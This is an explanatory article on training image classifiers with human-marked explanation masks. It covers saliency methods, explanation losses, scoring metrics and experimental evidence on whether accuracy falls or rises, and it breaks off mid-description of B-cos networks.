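# Does training image classifiers to give better explanations reduce their accuracy?

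## How explanations are trained and how accuracy could suffer

An image classifier is a program that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from images that people have labelled. The standard training algorithm, gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to lower a classification loss. This loss is a number that grows when the network assigns a low probability to the right label. Because the loss depends only on the network's answer, a network that recognises cows by the pasture behind them can score as well as one that recognises them by their shape, if every cow in the data stands in a pasture.

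Explanation supervision, also called model guidance or explanation-guided learning, adds a second training goal to that of classifying images correctly. People mark the part of each image that they consider relevant, and training penalises the network when its answer appears to depend on the rest. Pursuing this second goal could make the classifier less accurate even as its explanations improve. Experiments have produced some large losses in accuracy, some large gains and many changes near zero.

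### Saliency maps

Most of an image classifier is its backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. ResNet, VGG and DenseNet are common convolutional backbones, and the vision transformer (ViT) is a newer design. A convolutional backbone passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a set of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. A small final part of the network converts the backbone's final features into one score per class.

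Training on explanations requires an explanation in numerical form, and the usual choice is a saliency map: a heatmap that scores how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. The simplest kind is the input gradient. If y is the network's score for a class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the saliency of that pixel is

Sᵢ = |∂y / ∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives this value for every pixel at once, so the method is cheap. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed it on a laptop at 0.000045 seconds per small digit image, against 1.54 seconds for LIME, a method that alters the image many times and fits a simple model to the results. They also conceded a weakness. When an image lies far from the boundary between two classes, small changes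 to its pixels barely move the probability, and the gradient can be near zero even on the object itself.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on feature maps instead of pixels. Take the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer, each with Z positions. The first step averages the gradient of the class score over all the positions of a feature map, which gives that map a single weight:

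αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

The second step adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Suppose one feature map responds to whiskers and has weight 0.5 for "cat", while another responds to bark and has weight −0.2. Where the first has the value 4 and the second has 5, Grad-CAM gives 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Real feature maps seldom have such clear meanings. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those positions probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well without this step. On VGG the result is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, so for an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

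### The joint objective

The region marked as relevant is the mask, and it may be a box, an outline or a scribble. The mask enters training through an explanation loss, a penalty that grows as the saliency map departs from the mask. The full objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_class + λ · L_exp

The number λ is the explanation weight. When λ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. The resulting network is the baseline, trained on the same images without explanation supervision.

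This form goes back to Ross and colleagues, who labelled the two terms "right answers" and "right reasons". Their explanation loss takes the input gradient of the log probabilities summed over all classes, squares it at every pixel that a person has marked as irrelevant, and adds up the squares. They decided against requiring large gradients on the relevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. Later researchers have tried many variants. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four, which differ mainly in whether they penalize saliency outside the mask, reward it inside, or do both.

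In each training step, the network classifies a batch of images, and a backward pass produces a saliency map for the correct class of each image. The program compares each map with the image's mask. It then differentiates the whole objective, including the saliency map, with respect to the network's weights and updates them. Because the map is made of gradients, this means taking the gradient of a gradient, which rules out saliency methods that are not differentiable. Images without a mask can stay in the batch and contribute only their classification loss. At test time, the network receives only the image.

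Ross and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Their network, very small by present standards, had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units and scored 96% on ordinary test images. They then put a grey square in a corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. This made it a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of the intended task. Without the explanation loss, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test images. When the explanation loss penalised gradients in the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of the clean digits.

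Later tests of the same penalty went less well. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) applied it to chest X-rays in which the correlation between hospital of origin and an enlarged heart was reversed between training and testing. The baseline had an AUC of 0.70 and the penalised network 0.57. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained networks on small sets of geometric shapes and bird photographs and found that the 2017 penalty rarely beat training on labels alone.

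### Scoring an explanation

Two scores recur in this literature. IoU, short for intersection over union, first turns the saliency map into a region by keeping only the cells above a threshold. It then divides the overlap of that region and the mask by their union. The EPG score needs no threshold:

EPG = (positive saliency inside the mask) / (positive saliency in the whole map)

EPG stands for "energy pointing game". The original pointing game checked only whether the map's highest point fell inside the object's box. *Score-CAM* (2019) replaced that check with the share of the map's total that falls inside the box. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

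If a saliency map has four cells, with values 4 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, and the mask is the top row, the EPG score is (4 + 2) / (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. With the IoU threshold at half the maximum, only cells with a value of 2 or more count. Those are exactly the two cells in the mask, so IoU is a perfect 1.0 even though a quarter of the saliency is outside the mask.

The two scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. A map with 4 and 1 in the top row and zeros below has an EPG score of 1.0, higher than the first map's, but only one cell passes the threshold, so its IoU is lower, at 0.5. IoU also depends heavily on the threshold, and raising it to three quarters of the maximum lowers the first map's IoU to 0.5 as well. Rao and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out images, whereas Viviano and colleagues keep as many of the highest-valued pixels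 as the mask contains, so IoU scores from the two papers may not be directly comparable.

Both scores measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people marked as relevant. Fidelity is a separate property, which is how well an explanation shows what the network relies on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper from language research, makes the same distinction but calls fidelity "faithfulness", and it describes confusing the two properties as dangerous. The usual test of fidelity is to mask the parts of the image with the highest saliency and see whether the network's output changes more than when other parts are masked.

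If a network classifies images by a coloured patch in the corner, a saliency map that highlights the patch has high fidelity but no plausibility. After training with an explanation loss, the map may move to the object because the network has stopped using the patch, as intended. It may also move while the network still relies on the patch, because a saliency map only roughly summarises a network's behaviour and many different networks can share one map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that plausibility and fidelity diverged after explanation supervision.

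That gap is why the subject matters for overseeing AI systems. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that opaque decisions make human oversight harder in fields such as medicine. They also compare agreement with human masks to other proxies under Goodhart's law, because once it becomes the target, it can improve without the change in behaviour that people wanted. On the Alignment Forum, Quintin notes that many proposals for aligning AI use interpretability tools to steer training, and recommends saliency supervision as a testbed for doing so with imperfect tools.

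When networks are judged on both accuracy and an explanation score, there is often no single best one. Suppose network A has 90% accuracy and an EPG score of 0.60, B has 88% and 0.80, and C has 87% and 0.70. B is better than C on both scores, so C can be ruled out, but the choice between A and B depends on what the user values. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of trained models for which no other model is better on one score without being worse on another. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of networks trained on several tasks, notes that several objectives typically have no common optimum. Training with different values of λ gives networks with different scores, so Rao and colleagues run the final test on every network on the Pareto front for the validation data instead of picking one.

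### Why accuracy could fall

Ordinary training minimises only the classification loss, so training with the second goal as well can at best match that loss on the training images. This assumes that training finds the true minimum, which it may not do for large networks. On new images, the second goal could reduce accuracy in at least three ways.

The simplest way accuracy could suffer is that the mask excludes useful evidence, since backgrounds carry information. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. Networks they trained on the backgrounds alone were about 40–50% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained on the original photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. They also trained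 a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on test images with random backgrounds, but less accurate on the original photographs.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, confirmed that context helps newer and finer-grained classifiers. When they cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12–16 points across 35 networks. Given only backgrounds with the object removed, six representative networks still chose the right class 13.3% of the time on average, out of a thousand classes. The 12–16 point drop doesn't predict how much explanation supervision would reduce accuracy, because these networks learned with backgrounds present and lost them only at test time. A network trained without backgrounds from the start could learn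 more about the objects. The random-background experiment is a closer analogue because it changed the training.

Masks can also be wrong. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, used radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays and warn that such boxes may include a lot of normal tissue and may miss part of the disease. A box that is too large leaves room for shortcuts inside it, and a loss that requires saliency over the whole box pushes the network towards healthy tissue. Faruqui and Dubey therefore reward the network for concentrating saliency within the box, without requiring it to fill the box. A box that leaves out part of the disease is worse for accuracy, because training then penalises the use of real evidence. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which describes a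 tool for correcting classifiers by hand, also identifies a mismatch in format between people's masks, which are binary, and saliency maps, which have graded values.

Accuracy could also suffer because the two losses conflict during optimisation. Each training step updates the network's weights using the sum of the two losses' gradients. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) defines two gradients as conflicting when their dot product is negative. Take a network with only two weights, where the gradient of the classification loss is (3, 1) and that of the weighted explanation loss is (−3, 1). The dot product is −9 + 1 = −8 and the sum is (0, 2), so the first weight does not move, although both losses are steep in that direction. Tao and Shokri argue that such cancellation slows training or leads to a poor solution, and that it helps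 explain why joint-loss methods so often fail to beat training on labels alone. They also blame unreliable saliency methods, and the failures alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart. Their method instead alternates between the two losses, and its explanation step changes only one extra layer, leaving the backbone unchanged.

How much any of this affects accuracy depends on the size of λ. Ross and colleagues found that when λ is far too large, the classification loss becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing.

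### Why accuracy could rise

A label for a two-class task carries one bit of information. A mask carries a good deal more, since it rules out most of the image as a place to look for the rule. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, turned this intuition into a bound on a network's error on new data. Leaving out smaller terms, the standard bound for learning from n labelled images is

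error ≤ (error of the best available model) + 2 · (complexity of the set of models, given n images)

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. Explanation constraints exclude every model whose explanations differ too much from the prescribed ones. This makes the set smaller, so the second term falls. The first term may rise because the best model may be excluded, and if the constraint is too strict, no good classifier may remain.

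The size of the effect has been calculated for linear models on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, assuming the explanation fixes the direction of the model's gradient to within an angle τ. With many input dimensions, the complexity term is multiplied by about sin τ, so an angle of 30 degrees halves it. Halving the term without explanations would take four times as many labelled images, because it falls with the square root of their number. Image backbones are very different from linear models, and the calculation applies to a bound on the error rather than the error itself, but it suggests that masks should help most when there are few labelled images.

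Small experiments support this. Ross and colleagues made a set of five-by-five-pixel images that could be classified by either of two rules, one based on the colours of the four corners and the other on the colours of three pixels in the top row. When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 when it was trained on labels alone. When the penalty covered the corners instead, leaving only the top-row rule, accuracy was lower than with labels alone until the training set grew past a certain size. The top-row rule is fully reliable, but it was harder to learn.

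Tao and Shokri found that the benefit of explanations shrank as the data grew. They used their alternating method to train networks on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, marking the part of the head that distinguishes the two animals. They then tested whether the networks could tell plain triangles from circles. With 50 training images and balanced classes, average accuracy was 58.7% with labels alone and 77.2% with explanations. With 1,000 images, it was 84.6% with labels alone and 91.6% with explanations. When only a tenth of the 1,000 images were foxes, the advantage disappeared, with 83.4% for labels alone and 82.5% for explanations.

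Explanation training can also raise accuracy by removing shortcuts, but this gain appears only in a shifted test, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. An in-distribution test uses images like the training images, shortcut included. Viviano and colleagues ran both tests for pneumonia. In one version of the data, 90% of the sick patients in training had X-rays from one viewing angle, and the pattern was reversed at test time. The baseline's AUC was 0.20, far worse than guessing. Pushing the network's internal features to be the same for the full image and for a copy scrambled outside the mask raised the AUC to 0.68. When viewing angle and disease were unrelated, the same method cut the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

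Viviano and colleagues concluded that training with masks helps when the test data have shifted and hurts when they have not. Their results support a narrower conclusion about unshifted data, because the harm there came mostly from methods that use masked copies of the images. They also tested two penalties on input gradients, which are explanation losses in the strict sense. Without a shift, models trained with either penalty scored within 0.01 of the baseline for both pneumonia and enlarged hearts.

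### One trade-off in numbers

A made-up example shows how one classifier can be both worse and better than another. Two classes are equally common, and each image contains two cues, the background and the object. The background matches the label in 95% of training images and the object matches it in 90%, with independent errors.

A classifier trained without an explanation loss is most accurate when it always follows the background, which gives 95% accuracy. Using the object as well doesn't help. When the two cues agree, they give the same answer, and when they disagree, the background is right about two-thirds of the time (0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all images, against 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% for the object). A classifier that uses only the object scores 90%. Now suppose the background becomes uninformative, matching the label only half the time.

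| Classifier | In-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Free, follows the background | 95% | 50% |
| Confined to the object | 90% | 90% |

The explanation loss lowers accuracy by 5 points on the first test and raises it by 40 on the second, though the networks are the same. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that an in-distribution test still rewards the shortcut, so a lower score there is not simply a failure. If the images met in practice are a mixture, the confined classifier is more accurate once more than one in nine is shifted, because at that share the accuracy of the classifier trained without the explanation loss falls to 95 − 45 × (1/9) = 90.

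Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images. In the example, this procedure favours λ = 0 if those images contain the same shortcut as the training set, and the explanation loss then appears only to reduce accuracy. Ross and colleagues recognised this problem in 2017 and advised against relying on validation accuracy in such cases. They recommended raising λ until the two terms of the objective are about equal in size. This rule can be applied without shifted images, but it doesn't guarantee the right balance.

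## Gender and scene recognition from 100 training images

Accuracy and explanation quality can rise together when labelled images are scarce. In *RES*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation loss on two simple tasks, training each classifier on only 100 images. All three kinds improved both accuracy and IoU over the baseline.

### The two tasks

The first task was to tell whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. Gao and colleagues used COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and picked images whose captions contained "men" or "women". They dropped images whose captions contained both words, images with more than two people, and images with figures too unclear to recognise. The second task was to tell natural scenes from urban ones, using photographs from the Places365 collection. The nature class covered six categories, such as waterfalls and rainforests,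 and the urban class covered another six, such as bridges and driveways.

Each task had 1,600 images, and annotators drew a mask on every one. For the gender task, they first decided whether they could identify the person's gender, then outlined the areas that had helped them. They could also mark areas as irrelevant, and anything they left unmarked counted as undecided. A random split gave 100 images for training, 750 for validation and 750 for the final test. The training set was kept small to imitate a project that can collect only a few masks.

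Gao and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images as the backbone and trained it for 50 passes over the data. They made the saliency maps with Grad-CAM and ran every setting five times. To compute IoU, they scaled each map so its highest value was 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5.

### Three ways to compare a map with a mask

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRADIA, the simplest of the three methods. Its explanation loss is the L1 distance, which combines the absolute differences between the saliency map and the mask in each cell. In practice, squaring the differences instead made the loss more sensitive to careless outlines.

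Shen, Liao and colleagues introduced HAICS in *Human-AI interactive and continuous sensemaking* (2021). They built a browser tool that shows people a network's saliency maps and lets them correct the maps by drawing on them, and they reported a significant gain in accuracy on a real-world dataset. In the RES experiments, HAICS uses cross-entropy, the formula classifiers normally use for labels, to compare the map with both the relevant and the irrelevant marks.

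The two losses differ most where the map and the mask disagree badly. For a cell inside the mask, the target is 1. A saliency of 0.6 gives an L1 penalty of 0.4 and a cross-entropy penalty of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, while a saliency of 0.1 gives penalties of 0.9 and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Cross-entropy's much heavier penalty for large disagreements is a drawback when the mask is wrong.

Both methods treat the mask as correct. Gao and colleagues designed RES to account for three problems with masks. People draw outlines inaccurately, they miss relevant regions, and their masks are all-or-nothing while saliency maps have graded values. For example, someone who labels a photograph as wild nature may circle a few wildflowers and skip another because the circled ones already justify the label. GRADIA then penalises the network for using the skipped flower.

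The RES explanation loss has two terms. Let M be the saliency map, and let H be +1 where people marked a cell as relevant, −1 where they marked it as irrelevant and 0 where they marked nothing. Then

L_exp = max{0, ‖tanh(γ(M − a)) − H‖ − α} + d(M, blurred mask)

where both terms count only the cells with H ≠ 0. The skipped wildflower has H = 0, so using it costs the network nothing.

The first term measures whether each marked cell is on the correct side of a threshold a. A search picks the a that puts the most marked cells on the correct side. Suppose three relevant cells have saliency 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and two irrelevant cells have 0.4 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 gets four of the five right, and no other threshold does better. Gradient descent cannot use a hard threshold, which would turn these values into +1 or −1, because the slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump. RES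 replaces the step with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to +1, and γ sets how steep the curve is. With γ = 10, the cell at 0.6 becomes tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and the cell at 0.2 becomes tanh(−3) ≈ −0.995. The cell at 0.2 most needs to change, but the curve is nearly flat there, so this term gives it little push. Most of its push has to come from the second term, which compares the graded map directly with the mask.

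For that comparison, RES softens the mask's edges so that a slightly misplaced outline matters less. RES-G uses a fixed Gaussian blur, while RES-L learns the blur during training with a single layer of adjustable filters. But training RES-L can lower the penalty by changing the softened mask instead of the network. The first term limits this because it always uses the mask as drawn.

The last component is the slack α, the amount of disagreement that the first term leaves unpenalized. Gao and colleagues chose it by validation accuracy, settling on 0.001 for gender and 0.01 for scenes. The choice seems to matter little, since on the gender task RES-L beat the baseline at every value they tried between 0 and 0.3, including 0, which means no slack. RES has no separate explanation weight. It adds the two losses, which amounts to λ = 1.

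### Results with 100 images

The table gives the averages over five runs, with the spread of the accuracies.

| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Gender IoU | Scene accuracy (%) | Scene IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.35 ± 1.00 | 0.137 | 93.42 ± 0.43 | 0.386 |
| GRADIA | 70.01 ± 1.47 | 0.167 | 95.03 ± 0.35 | 0.396 |
| HAICS | 69.29 ± 0.50 | 0.176 | 94.89 ± 0.20 | 0.413 |
| RES-G | 71.33 ± 0.53 | 0.230 | 95.91 ± 0.31 | 0.460 |
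| RES-L | 70.39 ± 0.35 | 0.236 | 95.53 ± 0.54 | 0.446 |

RES-G gained 2.98 points on gender and 2.49 on scenes, or about 22 and 19 more correct answers out of 750. The scene gain is more impressive because the baseline already made few errors on scenes. The gains from GRADIA and HAICS on gender are about as large as the spread between runs.

Three annotators also rated the five methods' saliency maps, shown in random order, from 1 (inferior) to 5 (excellent). The baseline averaged 3.79, GRADIA 3.92, HAICS 3.95, RES-L 4.35 and RES-G 4.40. The other four methods all scored significantly higher than the baseline, and both versions of RES scored significantly higher than GRADIA and HAICS.

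Ratings are a useful check because IoU can mislead. In the GRADIA paper, Gao and colleagues also tested the Attention Branch Network, which has a separate branch for producing saliency maps. Training that branch on human corrections raised its IoU from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that annotators found reasonable fell from 23% to 6%. The new maps covered more of the person but also more of the surrounding objects.

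Engineers interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* agreed that accuracy should not be reduced, even when revising a model to remove bias. One said he would care less about better saliency maps if accuracy did not also improve. The correction tool developed from those interviews uses RES-G.

### Fewer images and more images

On the gender task, Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10, 20, 50 and 100 training images. RES raised accuracy by 2–5% and IoU by 60–80%. GRADIA and HAICS fell below the baseline at 10 and 20 images, and Gao and colleagues suggest that both methods overfitted to noise in the masks. This is plausible because, with ten images, one bad mask is a tenth of the supervision.

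The GRADIA paper, however, reports the opposite result at the same sizes of 10 and 20 training images. Gao and colleagues trained on 1, 5, 10 and 50 images from each of two classes, and GRADIA beat the baseline every time, by 7.7%, 5.8%, 3.3% and 1.9%. That earlier experiment used a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50, measured AUC instead of accuracy and averaged over ten random draws of the training images. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result, so it is unclear whether GRADIA harms accuracy when there are so few images.

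The accuracy benefit nearly disappears with many more training images. In the GRADIA paper's main experiment, a ResNet-50 learned the gender task from 3,500 photographs and was then fine-tuned using masks for 295 others. Accuracy rose from 82.13% to 82.93%, a difference of six out of 750 test images that was not statistically significant, while IoU rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

A more recent test on COCO gender images found a loss in accuracy. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on 1,198 images. The baseline reached 74.58% accuracy. Adding the "right reasons" penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017 lowered this to between 68.42% and 72.35%, depending on how the program chose images for feedback and the type of saliency map.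 The maps improved little at best, with their overlap with the masks, on a scale similar to IoU, going from 0.316 to between 0.301 and 0.356. The highest accuracy, 75.42%, came from a method that has no explanation loss and instead adds copies of training images with altered backgrounds, but this method fell below the baseline in its other five settings.

This does not directly contradict the RES results, because the loss, the backbone and the masks all differ. The RES annotators marked whatever had helped them decide, while Satriani and colleagues used outlines of the whole person, including clothing. They also reported only one set of figures, with no spread over repeated runs. Still, their result shows that a gain isn't guaranteed on the gender task.

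An independent repeat of the RES experiment would help, but *Visual Attention Prompted Prediction and Learning* (2023) does not provide one. It is a later paper from the same group and lists the same accuracies for both tasks, to the hundredth of a point, but gives ResNet-18 as the backbone. It also adds results on CT scans. With 30 training images for detecting pancreatic tumours, RES-G raised accuracy from 85.09% to 89.89%, while GRADIA lowered it to 83.13%. With 100 training images for lung nodules, GRADIA, HAICS and both versions of RES all beat the baseline's 66.40%, and RES-G did best of the four with 68.56%.

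### What the theorem bounds

Gao and colleagues also prove a theorem about how well RES generalises to new images. It concerns the expected total loss L, which is the classification loss plus the explanation loss, averaged over all the images that the network might meet. Write f* for the best possible classifier by that measure and f̂ for the one that training finds from N images. Then, with high probability,

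L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · C₁‖θ*‖ / m^(r/2) + 2C₂ / √N + 2δ

The first term is the error from using a network of limited size, and it shrinks as m, which reflects the number of parameters, grows. The second comes from having only N training images. The third comes from training that may stop short of the minimum by an amount δ. L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply the classification loss and the explanation loss can change, θ* stands for the parameters of f*, and C₁, C₂ and r don't depend on N.

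The theorem compares a network trained with RES to the classifier that does best on the same total loss, not to the baseline. That classifier may itself be worse at naming the class than one trained on labels alone. Suppose the best total loss is 0.5, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.1, and the baseline's classification loss is 0.3. A trained network with a total loss of 0.6 satisfies the bound whether its classification loss is 0.2, which is better than the baseline's, or 0.5, which is worse.

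The explanation loss makes the bound looser, because without it L₂ is zero and the first term is smaller. Masks might be expected to substitute for labelled images in the second term, but that term relies on an assumption that the gap between training loss and expected loss falls with √N, and the proof doesn't show that masks make it fall faster. The bound by Pukdee and colleagues is more relevant to the question because its explanation constraints do reduce the complexity term.

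### Better reasons or more information

The case for RES therefore rests on the experiments, which can be interpreted in two ways. The masks may have made the network rely on better evidence, or they may have helped simply because they added information to each image.

The RES networks required more annotation than the baseline, because they had 100 masks as well as the same number of labels. Annotators could have labelled more photographs instead of drawing masks. Gao and colleagues had 750 more labelled photographs in the validation set, which they used to choose α, but they don't report how a baseline would do with some of those added to its training data. Researchers were already using marked regions as extra training data before deep learning became dominant. In *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, Donahue and Grauman (2011) converted highlighted regions into synthetic contrast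 examples and trained classifiers of scenes and of human attractiveness on them.

The amount of information can't fully explain the gains, though. HAICS also learned from both the relevant and the irrelevant marks, but it gained 0.94 points on gender while RES-G gained 2.98, so the way a loss uses the mask clearly matters too.

If better reasons produced the gains, we would expect the methods with the best maps to be the most accurate. Among the supervised methods, this holds only loosely. GRADIA has a lower IoU but a higher accuracy than HAICS on both tasks. RES-L has the highest IoU on gender but is less accurate than RES-G. These gaps are small enough to be noise, so they are only weak evidence against the link, but they don't support it.

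The scene results also cast doubt on whether accuracy rose because the network stopped using irrelevant evidence. Gao and colleagues measured precision (how much of the highlighted area people had marked as relevant) and recall (how much of the relevant area the map highlighted). On gender, RES-G raised precision from 53% to 76%, as expected if the network had stopped using dogs and furniture as evidence. On scenes, it raised recall from 61% to 83%, but precision fell slightly, from 90% to 88%. The baseline was already using mostly relevant evidence, so there was little bad evidence to remove, yet accuracy still rose by 2.49 points. Using more of the relevant area may have helped.

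The most telling numbers are in the GRADIA paper, where Gao and colleagues counted right and wrong answers separately for reasonable and unreasonable maps, as judged by annotators. These are the counts for the 3,500-image experiment:

| | Right, reasonable map | Wrong, reasonable map | Right, unreasonable map | Wrong, unreasonable map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 306 | 33 | 310 | 101 |
| GRADIA | 518 | 94 | 104 | 34 |

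In the baseline, the network was right on 90% of the images with a reasonable map and on 75% of the others. After training, 612 of the 750 maps were reasonable and accuracy was 82.9%. Accuracy would have been about 87.5% if the baseline rates had held, but the network was now right on only 85% of the images with a reasonable map. Good maps and right answers went together in the baseline at least partly because both are easier to get on easy images, so improving a map need not correct the answer. Gao and colleagues offer another reason for the shortfall: GRADIA sometimes shrank the highlighted area so far that it no longer contained anything a person could use to recognise the gender.

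The two readings also overlap when there are only 100 images. Dogs may, by chance, appear mostly beside men, and a network can learn that pattern even though it won't hold in the test set. A mask that marks the dog as irrelevant both gives the network information and improves its reasons. This would explain why the gains appear on an ordinary in-distribution test, and why they fade with thousands of images, where such coincidences average out.

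It is hard to say whether that happened here, because IoU and human ratings both measure plausibility. Gao and colleagues did not hide the dog and check whether the network's prediction changed. They also did not train with randomly placed masks, which would show how much of the gain comes from having any such penalty.

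## Object recognition on PASCAL VOC and COCO

Networks trained to recognise dozens of kinds of object from thousands of photographs usually lose some accuracy when their explanation scores improve. The fullest evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, who in 2023 trained hundreds of networks with different explanation losses, saliency maps and values of λ. They plotted accuracy against explanation quality for each combination, so the plots show both the improvement in explanations and any loss of accuracy.

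They used two standard collections of everyday photographs. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 20 classes, such as cat and bicycle, and 2,501 training images. COCO 2014 has 80 classes and 73,872 training images. Both come with a box around each object. One photograph may show a person, a dog and a car, so the network answers yes or no for every class. A network that always answered no would be right most of the time, which makes plain accuracy a poor measure here. Rao and colleagues report the F1 score instead:

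F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the network's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of the classes present that the network finds. If a network gives 10 yes answers, 8 of them right, and the images contain 16 labels in all, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. Rao and colleagues found the same trends with mean average precision, another common measure.

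### Four explanation losses

The mask M for a class is 1 inside the boxes around all objects of that class and 0 elsewhere. Let A be the saliency map with negative values set to zero, scaled so that its highest value is 1. If the map has N cells and n of them are inside the mask, the four losses are

L1 = (1/N) · Σ |M − A|

PPCE = −(1/n) · Σ M · ln A

RRR* = Σ (1 − M) · A²

Energy = −EPG

L1 is the GRADIA loss from the gender and scene experiments. It is lowest when saliency is at its maximum everywhere inside the box and zero everywhere outside. PPCE (per-pixel cross-entropy) comes from HAICS, but this version counts only the cells inside the box, so it rewards high saliency there and does not penalize saliency outside.

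RRR* extends the "right reasons" penalty of Ross and colleagues to any kind of saliency map. It penalises saliency outside the bounding box, whether positive or negative, and does not constrain saliency inside it. Rao and colleagues introduced the Energy loss, which is the negative of the EPG score. It rewards a larger share of saliency inside the box, regardless of where in the box that saliency lies.

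The next table shows the losses for four 2×2 maps. The box covers the top row, and lower numbers are better.

| Top row / bottom row | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 / 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| 4, 1 / 0, 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, 4 / 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, 4 / 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

PPCE gives a perfect score to the last map, which highlights the whole image. L1 gives its best score only to the map that fills the box evenly. This is a problem when the box contains background. For example, a box around a bicycle includes whatever is visible between the wheels, and both L1 and PPCE push the network to use it. RRR* and Energy give their best score to the second map as well, so a network can focus on the useful part of the box.

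RRR* penalizes faint saliency spread over a large background much less than the Energy loss does. Suppose one cell inside the box has the value 100 and a thousand cells outside have the value 1. After scaling, each outside cell is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001, so RRR* totals only 0.1. But most of the saliency is in the background, so the EPG score is only 100/1,100, or about 0.09, and the Energy loss would penalize the map heavily.

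### Networks with exact saliency maps

Rao and colleagues applied the losses to three versions of ResNet-50, each with its own kind of saliency map. For the ordinary version, they multiplied each pixel's value by its gradient. They also made maps from deeper layers by treating the layer's feature maps as the input. At the final layer, this is almost the same as Grad-CAM, because ResNet-50 ends by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. The gradient is therefore the same at every position within each feature map, so Grad-CAM's averaging step has no effect.

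Multiplying inputs by gradients can give contributions that don't add up to the output. For example, if a unit computes max(0, x − 1), where the −1 is a constant called a bias, its output at x = 3 is 2, but input times gradient gives 3 × 1 = 3. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the path from a blank input to the real one. Here the gradient is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 from there to x = 3, so the average is 2/3 and the contribution is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which matches the output. On a full network, this takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image, which makes training very slow.

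Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, removed the bias from every layer of a network and called the result an X-DNN. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient stays the same along the path from a zero input to the image. One gradient calculation therefore gives the exact Integrated Gradients result. They found that removing the biases had only a minor effect on accuracy.

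B-cos networks change the basic unit itself. An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by its input x, which gives |w| · |x| · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

output = |x| · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

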